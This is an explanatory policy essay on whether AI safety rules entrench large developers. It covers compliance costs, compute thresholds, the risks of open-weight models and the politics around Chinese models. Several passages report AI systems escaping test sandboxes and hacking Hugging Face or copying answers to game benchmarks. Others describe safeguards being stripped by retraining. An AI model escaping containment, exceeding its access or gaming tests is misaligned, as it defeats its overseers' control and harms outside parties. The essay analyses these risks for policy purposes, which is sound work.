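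The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 reported that the Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants, but it gave no figure for developers' costs. Differences between state laws add to the fixed cost of compliance. Pozza and colleagues note that New York gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident and California gives them 15 days, so a company needs a procedure that satisfies both. *SB 53 FAQs*, written by a supporter of the California bill, argues that a company already complying with one such law can comply with another at little extra cost.

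European cost estimates are much larger, but they cover "high-risk" uses of AI, not the development of general-purpose models. A study for the European Commission put the cost of compliance at about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or 17% of investment, according to DataGuidance. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, applied the 17% to all AI spending and estimated a total cost of more than €30 billion. CEPS, the Brussels research institute that led the original study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that only about 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, and that the full 17% would apply only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements.

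CEPS accepted that small companies could face a substantial bill. Setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it would cost €71,400 a year. Commission staff left this out of their own assessment because most companies already had such systems, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a later estimate from the German AI Association, an industry group, of €300,000 a year for certification and staff. A start-up that sells exam-marking software might have to pay these costs even if it built the product on a free open-weight model.

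These estimates count staff, paperwork and tests. They leave out delay and legal risk, which could cost a small developer much more.

### Evidence from privacy law and drug approval

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to companies of every size since 2018, gives some idea of what happens without a broad exemption. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used fewer outside technology vendors after it took effect, and that concentration among those vendors rose by 17%. The research review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) says the main beneficiaries were companies such as Google and Facebook. But *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large change in the distribution of trackers across apps in Google's UK store, where some small, specialised tracking companies had won fairly high market shares.

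Concentration among existing companies also differs from entry by new ones. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls the evidence on how the GDPR affected small firms and innovation weak and inconclusive. Interviews with German start-ups that relied on personal data did not settle whether the law had helped or hurt innovation, while other researchers reported that it raised barriers to entry. The paper predicts that the AI Act will raise these barriers too, and that large companies will maintain their investment in Europe while smaller ones reduce theirs.

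Approval rules also impose delays. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license frontier models in the way the US government certifies aircraft, reports that companies which submit many products are likely to get faster approvals and need less evidence. The regulator already knows them, so they can have this advantage without lobbying. The paper does not measure the gap between large and small companies, but it reports that the median US review of a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. A drug company with years of patent protection can survive an 11-month wait, but an AI developer's model might be out of date by then. This is a serious argument against licensing, though not against laws such as SB 53 that require no approval.

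### How exemptions wear out

Compute thresholds exempt small developers only while those developers train below them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A developer whose latest model used a tenth of the threshold would reach it in about 17 months if its training compute grew at that rate. Epoch AI's likely range of four- to sixfold growth gives 15 to 20 months.

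That trend describes the five largest models at any time, not those of small developers. A company with a constant training budget can increase its compute only as chips improve. According to Epoch AI, chip performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, so a tenfold increase would take nearly six years. A fixed threshold therefore soon covers companies that try to keep up with the frontier, but it takes much longer to cover the others.

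The cost of reaching the compute threshold is also falling. *SB 53 FAQs* cites an estimate of $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP training run in mid-2024. If the whole cost has since fallen as fast as chip prices, such a run would cost less than $30 million at the end of 2026, which a well-funded start-up could afford. California's revenue test now does more than its compute threshold to spare small companies the heaviest duties.

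Raising the threshold would keep start-ups exempt but might also exempt dangerous models. According to *Certified Safe*, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. It cites a projection that by 2028 developers could match a 2024 model at the 10^26 threshold for $1 million. A regulator would want to raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable and lower it to keep covering the same abilities. California has left this problem to its Department of Technology, which must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

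Training compute may also become a worse guide to a model's abilities. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that the largest initial training runs seemed to be producing smaller gains, and that developers were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Regulators might then have to watch many more companies, including some with modest training budgets. Training compute has kept growing since then, so the threshold still has some use, but a model's abilities now depend on other factors too.

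### The regulatory cliff

A sharp threshold gives growing companies a reason to stop just below it. In the invented example, a $99 million training run is exempt and earns a profit of $19.8 million, while a $101 million run earns $15.2 million after the cost of the audit. The company would have to spend $124 million on a run to match the profit from the $99 million one.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, calls this a "regulatory cliff" and argues that it affects open models most, mainly because of liability rather than the price of audits. A developer that crosses the threshold may become responsible for what strangers do with its model, and be judged by standards drawn mostly from closed companies' practices. Exemptions would then leave plenty of open models just short of the frontier, and anyone who needed the best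 model would have to rent it from a few companies.

How much a developer's burden grows when it crosses a regulatory threshold depends on the law. The increase would have been large under SB 1047, which would have banned some releases. SB 53 puts only light duties on developers below its revenue threshold, and even a large developer faces penalties of at most $1 million per violation. A company seems unlikely to abandon a frontier model to avoid those penalties.

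The commentary's examples also suggest that companies hold back from openly releasing their most capable models even without legal pressure. In August 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight model, GPT-OSS, two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5. Meta delayed its largest open model. No American law required either decision. AI Frontiers attributes them partly to excessive caution about unproven risks, but companies also have a commercial reason not to give away their best products, and that reason would remain if the cliff were removed.

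### What open release adds to the bill

Open-weight developers may find it harder than closed developers to recover the same compliance costs. A closed developer can spread the cost of an audit over its customers. When the weights are public, any company with servers can sell access to the model, and competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points out. The hosts can sell the audited model without sharing the developer's audit costs.

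Liability for other people's modifications is harder to budget for. According to AI Frontiers, by August 2025 developers had shared more than 38,000 models derived from Mistral's, 140,000 from Meta's Llama and 160,000 from Alibaba's Qwen. No company could test them all. If a court could hold the original developer responsible for a harmful derivative, the developer's legal risk would grow with the model's popularity even if its revenue did not. An insurer would struggle to price that risk, and a small company could not bear it alone.

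SB 53 avoids much of this problem. *SB 53 FAQs*, which describes an earlier draft of the bill, explains that developers would not be punished for failing to report misuse they could not have known about. Their emergency shutdown plans had to cover only model copies under their control. The bill also did not change existing liability for the harm itself.

Because open-weight developers cannot monitor or withdraw a model after release, they also have to look for problems beforehand, including those that appear when someone retrains the model. They therefore pay for more testing before the model has earned anything.

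Businesses that use open models also face uncertainty. Adapting a downloaded model to a company's products can take months, and the company will hesitate to start if the government might soon restrict that model. In July 2026, when US officials were considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argued that start-ups and other business users would bear most of the cost. More than 20 large technology companies and an association of 200 small ones lobbied against the limits. Their lobbying shows that businesses take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how many have already chosen a closed model because of it.

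### Rules designed to prevent capture

Legislators could replace the compute threshold with a performance test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would apply audits to AI models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. As the frontier advances, older models would drop out without any change in the law. But a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would be covered, and a small company that caught up cheaply through distillation would lose its exemption. *Frontier AI Auditing* also acknowledges that a specialised model can be dangerous while scoring poorly on general tests. A revenue test protects small companies more reliably, but it would place only light duties on a rich start-up with powerful models and few sales.

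A safe harbour is a legal promise that anyone who meets stated conditions will not be liable. For open weights, the conditions might be an outside evaluation before release, disclosure of the results to a government institute and a written explanation of why the developer chose to publish. AI Frontiers opposes most restrictions but would accept those three steps as requirements if they proved necessary. A developer that met the conditions would know it was not liable for what strangers did with its model. The objection is that evaluators can miss a danger, nobody can recall the weights, and victims would then have no one to sue who could pay. If legislators made the conditions strict enough to prevent this, the safe harbour would start to resemble a licence.

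The Manhattan Institute proposed a different bargain in October 2026. The leading laboratories want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the copying of their models. They would get it if they released capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This would give small companies a steady supply of models to build on. But it would also let the largest developers coordinate with one another, which people who fear a cartel want to prevent. Those developers would also have a strong incentive to make the free models as weak as the bargain allowed.

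Governments could also pay for testing or do it themselves. *Certified Safe* suggests charging developers fees and using some of the money to subsidize small and new companies, and it considers their burden fairly easy to relieve this way. Fees already supply slightly more than half of the $4.6 billion that the US drug regulator spends on the safety of medical products. But *Certified Safe* also warns that an agency that depends on large companies' fees may become reluctant to offend them. Hiring is another obstacle. The US aviation regulator employs more than 1,400 people to certify aircraft, but only about 5% of people with doctorates in AI work in government. If an understaffed agency fell behind, the delays would hurt the companies with the least cash most.

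Private auditors, licensed by the state and competing for business, might be faster and cheaper. The usual objection is that developers would choose the most lenient one. Auditors also depend on their clients for access. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could ask only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

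Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying how far each could see into a model, how many questions it could ask and how large it was. More questions and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. But inside access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off a false answer as the model's own. In a third experiment, on detecting lies by four large language models, seeing one internal layer accounted for most of the improvement. The first two experiments used small, purpose-built models, and none of the three estimated what an audit would cost. Still, the results suggest that independent auditors with little access could do only part of the work. Open-weight developers have an advantage here because an auditor can download the model and look inside without negotiating for access, but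 the auditor still can't inspect the company's conduct that way.

Public computing addresses the cost of building and studying models more than the cost of complying with rules. SB 53 created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The California Legislature reported that the planning would cost an estimated $2.5 million, while the cost of running the cluster was unknown. That sum would buy about 83 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip, at the 2024 price of about $30,000 each. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Even a much better-funded public cluster would not let a start-up train a frontier model, but university researchers could use it to test one that they had downloaded.

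## Are open-weight models more dangerous than closed ones?

Safety rules are easier to justify, whatever their drawbacks, if the danger they address is real. Critics of the leading AI companies say the danger is overstated, especially for open-weight models. Neither side had many measurements until 2025. Since then, OpenAI, independent researchers and two governments have tested how much harm open-weight models could help people do, and both sides have drawn new arguments from a real cyberattack in July 2026.

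### What a developer gives up by publishing

People who consider open-weight models more dangerous argue that anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards, that nobody can monitor what they then do with it, and that nobody can reverse the release.

The evidence for the first step is strong. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI removed the safeguards from GPT-OSS, which the company was preparing to release. Their version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model appeared to resist manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open models, but CAISI noted that people who run such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards.

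The UK government's AI Security Institute says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers cannot monitor every copy of a model or ban its users once the weights are public.

A company can withdraw a closed model from all its users, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The US Commerce Department had told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. A customer whose business depended on those models might see this as an argument for open weights.

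Closed models have weaknesses too. Users sometimes use prompts to bypass their safeguards, and someone may steal the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model through the company's fine-tuning service. But a provider that discovers such a problem can correct it for everyone.

The three steps are therefore sound, but they matter only if a model can make it easier for someone to do serious harm.

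### The argument over marginal risk

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that the risks of publishing some future models might outweigh the benefits. It suggested that developers of such models could pursue many of the same benefits in other ways, such as releasing a model in stages or giving vetted researchers access. It also argued that the security advantages of open-source software might not carry over to AI. Maintainers can usually fix a bug that a volunteer finds in a program, but a harmful ability in a model is harder to repair, and someone who wants to use that ability will not install the repaired version.

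Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked what open models add to the risk from closed models, search engines and other existing tools. Their framework for assessing this marginal risk has six steps:

1. Identify who might misuse the model, and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
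4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A model can write fraudulent emails, but so can criminals, and a filter that blocks malicious links works equally well whether a person or a model wrote the text. To use invented numbers, if criminals succeeded 1,000 times a year without open models and 1,030 times with them, the marginal risk of open models would be the 30 additional successes rather than all 1,030.

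Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier studies of misuse, including phishing, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Most had shown that a model could help with something harmful, but not that it helped more than the tools people already had. Studies of biological weapons misuse, for instance, needed to compare a model's answers with what the same person could find on the internet. The clearest exception concerned sexual abuse images of children, which open image generators had made easier to produce.

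The two papers are compatible. Seger and colleagues worried mainly about future models, while Kapoor and colleagues assessed the evidence on existing ones and found it inadequate, but did not conclude that the risk was small. They disagreed more about who should have to prove what before a release. In 2024 the US government's NTIA largely adopted the marginal-risk approach when it advised against restrictions.

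### OpenAI attacks its own model

Wallace and colleagues tried to supply the missing comparison by testing GPT-OSS. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, which is little help in judging a copy that no longer refuses. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, who could retrain such a model but not build one from scratch. They retrained GPT-OSS to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

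They then compared it with three Chinese open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on OpenAI's test of the practical biology knowledge that scientists rarely write down, and lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It beat an approximate expert score of 20% on written questions about the stages of a biological attack, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, the model with web browsing performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model.

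Retraining barely improved GPT-OSS's hacking ability. Without hints, neither GPT-OSS nor o3 completed any of five hacking exercises on simulated computer networks. The researchers estimated that GPT-OSS would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group concluded that even the retrained model fell short of the High level in both fields, and the company released GPT-OSS.

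OpenAI was assessing a product it wanted to release, so it had an interest in a reassuring result. It also gave the model fairly basic tools, which may have understated what a skilled attacker could achieve. But the researchers did not retrain the rival open models, so those models' worst case was probably higher than their scores. That would make GPT-OSS's contribution even smaller.

Wallace and colleagues also described a problem with relying on marginal risk alone. If each open model is only slightly more capable than the last, no single release adds much risk, but together the releases can reach a dangerous level. For example, ten releases that each raise a test score by three points raise it by thirty in total. The researchers therefore advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

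### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI jointly tested the model's hacking ability and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The ExploitBench test measures how far a model gets towards a working attack using each of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model at hacking. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker likes on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

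The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best US models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it initial access. Their simulation was easier than many real targets because it had no human defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route to the end. Still, when OpenAI tested models on its own simulated networks a year earlier, none completed any of them unaided. The networks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the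 reassuring results for GPT-OSS were out of date.

The testers measured the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models with the American models' safeguards switched off, to see their full ability. The public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so an ordinary criminal would get all of its ability, but only as much of a closed model's ability as the safeguards allow.

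Price also matters, because an attacker may need many attempts. AISI calculated that a full-length attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

Governments have tested few of the models most relevant to this question. A former US State Department official writes in Just Security that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to receive a standalone assessment from AISI, founded in 2023. The official adds that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but the results languished inside the government.

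### Teaching a model less

Since users can remove a model's refusals, some developers try to stop it from learning dangerous things. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, describes models with 6.9 billion weights trained on data from which the researchers had removed material related to biological threats. The models resisted deliberate retraining for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens, apparently more than previous studies had tried. Retraining on harmless data did not restore the missing knowledge either, although it undid some other safeguards.

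Filtering has limits. One kind of attack worked surprisingly well on one version of the test, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a person or a search tool supplies.

OpenAI got less encouraging results when it roughly halved the amount of several biology-related datasets used to train GPT-OSS. The model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the data still leaves a good deal to learn from.

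Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking ability by removing cyber-related data and exercises from its training while keeping general programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering. The filtered version failed twice as often but still outperformed its predecessor. Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology because people who understand software well enough to write it can often find its flaws.

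Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It may have succeeded, since closed models were further ahead. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, the model matched an Anthropic model released in June. No open-weight model had reached that level before. A developer that stays behind the frontier can still make a dangerous ability available to people who could not get it from a closed provider.

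### The attack on Hugging Face

On the day Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, the model-hosting company Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the system got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no sign that the system had tampered with public models.

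After the attack, Hugging Face's security team had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. It first sent them to leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Fortune (2026) noted that the use of a Chinese model attracted more attention than the attack.

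Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a hacking benchmark, with their refusals reduced to measure their full ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software for installing programs and eventually got online. They then broke into Hugging Face to get the benchmark's solutions from its database. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion mainly to the unreleased model.

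Supporters of open weights could fairly point out that closed models carried out the attack and an open one helped the victim. Keeping weights private did not prevent the accident. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's models also got out of internal tests and hacked companies.

The incident also supports the other side. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while their usual safeguards were off, and anyone can run a published model that way. OpenAI then deactivated the unreleased model and restricted access to it, which it could not have done if other people had copies. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

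Closed providers can also help defenders by relaxing safeguards for organisations they have checked. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. But a defender has to join before an emergency, trust the provider with its data and stay on good terms with it. A defender that has already installed an open model avoids all three requirements.

Open models have also escaped from tests. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached the internet during a test by the company Frontier Security and copied the answers from a public website, without hacking anyone. The security expert Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison (2026), believed that a 2025 open-weight model with purpose-built tools could escape and attack most networks much as OpenAI's models had. GPT-OSS's poor results count against that, though OpenAI did not give it the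 kind of tools Ptacek had in mind.

Counting such incidents cannot show which kind of model is more dangerous. The most capable models are closed, and their developers often test them with safeguards off, so closed models have more opportunities to cause such accidents.

Deliberate misuse is hard to count for a different reason. A closed provider can search its records for misuse, but a model on a private computer leaves no records with its developer. When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, it did not know whether the intruder was using an open or a closed model. Militants of Boko Haram in Nigeria have used AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks, according to a New York Times report cited in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). That is evidence that closed providers' safeguards fail, but the shortage of known cases involving open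 models is only weak evidence that people rarely misuse them.

### Who gains more from wide access?

Supporters of open weights argue that wide access makes society safer overall. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter that technology companies signed that July, says that defenders need models comparable to those their attackers use. It adds that outsiders can examine open models for faults, and that dependence on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The letter accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. AISI worries about misuse but also says that some of its own safety research needs access to weights.

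Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's website that wide access seemed at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders as the reverse. Which side benefits more probably differs between cybersecurity and biology.

In cybersecurity, a defender can use the same model as the attacker, find a flaw first and distribute a fix to every affected computer. Hugging Face had closed the flaws that let the intruder in by the time it disclosed the attack. Moonshot argues that open models also let more organisations check old software that receives little attention. This defence works well for companies with a security team, but a small hospital or town council may take months to install a fix, and an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

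Open models trail closed ones by some months in hacking ability. AISI regards this delay as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Publishing a model immediately would remove the delay, but never publishing it would leave many defenders dependent on a provider's permission. For most models, it may be better to publish after defenders have spent a few months concentrating on fixing security flaws.

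Defences against a biological attack can't be rolled out like a software update. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. Scientists can now design a vaccine quickly, but testing it, manufacturing it and getting it to billions of people still takes time. Giving everyone the same model does not speed up most of that work.

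It is less clear how much current models would help an attacker. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models outperform experts with doctorates on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory procedures and solving problems in the laboratory. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. But an attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill to produce a weapon. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 did not cover biology.

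Amodei's argument about biology is thus a forecast rather than a measurement, as he acknowledged when he called for tests to settle the matter. It still deserves more weight than the equivalent argument about hacking, because a single successful biological attack could kill a great many people before anyone had a countermeasure.

### Where restricted users would go

Even if open models add risk, restricting them might not remove it. Gomes argues that people who lose legal access without getting a supervised alternative will turn to informal copies, foreign cloud services or providers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of what these people do. Countries without the computers to train their own models would also depend more on the few that have them.

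His evidence comes mostly from related cases. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. These cases show that people get round restrictions, but not how many would get round a restriction on weights, or whether they would be the dangerous ones. A restriction on chips can also be useful despite smuggling if it makes them scarcer and more expensive.

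The argument is most persuasive for models already published. Hugging Face alone hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and a ban would mainly affect people who obey it. Amodei agreed that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, since the people he feared were unlikely to be running legitimate ones. The argument is weaker for a model whose weights are still private, because copies can't circulate unless the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them.

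### From risk to law

The evidence supports the claim that publishing weights adds some risk whenever a model has dangerous abilities that people cannot easily get elsewhere, but gives less support to the claim that the added risk is always large. OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-OSS added little risk in 2025. By late 2026, open weights probably added substantial hacking risk, since a downloadable model could carry out attacks that only closed models had managed a few months earlier. The added risk in biology remains uncertain.

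Even a large added risk would not show that the law should treat open models as a separate category. A law could impose the same test on every sufficiently capable model, as Amodei proposed, and judge each model in the form an attacker could use. Testers would retrain a copy of an open model to do harm, while they would test a closed model with its safeguards on and account for the chance that someone will get past them or steal the weights. As under SB 1047, dangerous open models would fail more often, but they would fail because an attacker could actually do more with them.

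Governments could also allow publication and spend money on defence, by helping small organisations update their software or by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. These measures protect against misuse of both open and closed models, and against attackers who use no AI. They are also the only measures that help with weights already in circulation. Their weakness is that they take time to put in place. A model can spread around the world in a day, while a vaccine factory takes years to build.

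Any rule on publishing model weights would also have to cover Chinese developers, who made the most capable open models in these tests. A restriction on American companies alone would have left Kimi K3 available to everyone. Amodei conceded that safety testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective. He thought that might be possible for biological weapons, which threaten China as well.

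## Why did the accusation return in 2025 and 2026?

When critics first accused the leading laboratories of seeking a regulatory moat, the most important open-weight developer was Meta, and people argued about whether safety rules would stop it from publishing its weights. By 2026 the best open-weight models came from China. Officials who wanted to keep those models out of the United States could call them a foreign threat or stolen property, without having to show that publishing weights was dangerous. American companies that sold closed models would gain whichever argument officials used.

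Exempting small developers, the usual answer to the accusation, does not help here, because a ban on Chinese models would take cheap models away from American start-ups of every size. The ban would also suit a dominant company better than most safety rules would, because it would remove rivals without raising the company's own costs.

### DeepSeek R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, under a licence that allows commercial use. Like OpenAI's o1, R1 reasoned through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, a loss of almost $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether AI developers would need so many chips.

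Much of the alarm came from a misleading comparison. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, cost under $6 million, and commentators compared this with the entire budgets of American laboratories. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi likens this to comparing what one company spends on apples with what another spends on food. He adds that within two weeks it was clear that American developers were still ahead.

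R1 changed the politics anyway. When Altman told senators in 2023 that only a few companies would be able to train the most advanced models, nearly all the candidates were American. Now a foreign company had come close to matching those models and had released its own for free. The technology analyst Ben Thompson complained that American policy had turned to regulatory capture and blocking rivals instead of out-innovating them, according to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson's OpenAI critique* (2025). Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source.

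Others concluded that the government should do more to hold China back. Senator Hawley, who had warned in 2023 that industries capture their regulators, introduced a bill against importing Chinese AI technology, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Critics said it could make downloading R1 a crime. In an essay that January, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's success made controls on chip exports more important.

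In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. It called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", and compared the risk of building on DeepSeek's models to that of using equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. It suggested that countries with the easiest access to American chips should ban Chinese equipment and any Chinese models that violated users' privacy or created security risks. A spokesperson then told the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI did not want to restrict people from using DeepSeek, and that the proposal concerned conditions for foreign data centres.

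The submission also said that the United States needed both open and closed models, so it was not a request to ban open weights as such. But it blurred the distinction between using DeepSeek's app, which sends personal data to China, and running R1 on an American server, which does not. The privacy argument therefore applies only to the app, though a downloaded model could still contain hidden flaws.

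### Sacks, Clark and Amodei

Trump's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, endorsed open models. It left developers to decide whether to publish weights, and told the government to create a supportive environment for those who did. The plan, which the White House adviser Dean Ball helped write, argued that open models could become global standards in business and research and that those standards should be American, which made national security an argument for open weights as well as against them.

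Other officials, by contrast, wanted to restrict Chinese AI. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List in 2025. American companies need a licence to supply certain goods, software and technology to anyone on that list. The department also circulated draft rules against Chinese open models. The White House considered an order under which American companies could host such models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who didn't want regulation to stifle innovation stopped all three efforts.

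The accusation against Anthropic returned that October over a different matter. Clark's essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* compared advanced AI to a mysterious creature that people should not mistake for a simple machine. Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

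Clark found the attack perplexing. He answered that working with start-ups had shaped Anthropic's views on regulation, including its preference for a federal standard. A week later Amodei published a longer reply. He cited SB 53's exemption for smaller companies and said start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

Amodei's reply is a good answer to Sacks's comments, which were about state laws, but a weaker answer to the worry about open models. A start-up can be Anthropic's customer and still want a free model to switch to when prices rise.

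### Kimi K3 and Dean Ball's prediction

The day before Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Semafor reported that rumors of a White House move against Chinese open models had circulated in Washington for weeks. K3 then beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website, at roughly 40% lower cost (Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026)). Google's shares fell 4.4% that day and Nvidia's fell just over 2%, a much milder reaction than the one to R1. A week later, government testers reported that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking.

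By then Sacks had given up his White House title, but he co-chaired a presidential council on science and technology. On 17 July he wrote that K3 was "concerning" and that the United States was hampering itself with proposals such as government approval of new models. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed that the government should be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Sacks told Axios that the danger was controls driven by hysteria, fear and "companies seeking regulatory capture".

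In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) expected the release of K3's weights to have a vast range of positive effects, including a boom in entrepreneurship. But Clark also expected it to spread "broadly uncontrollable powerful AI" and bring risks nobody could foresee.

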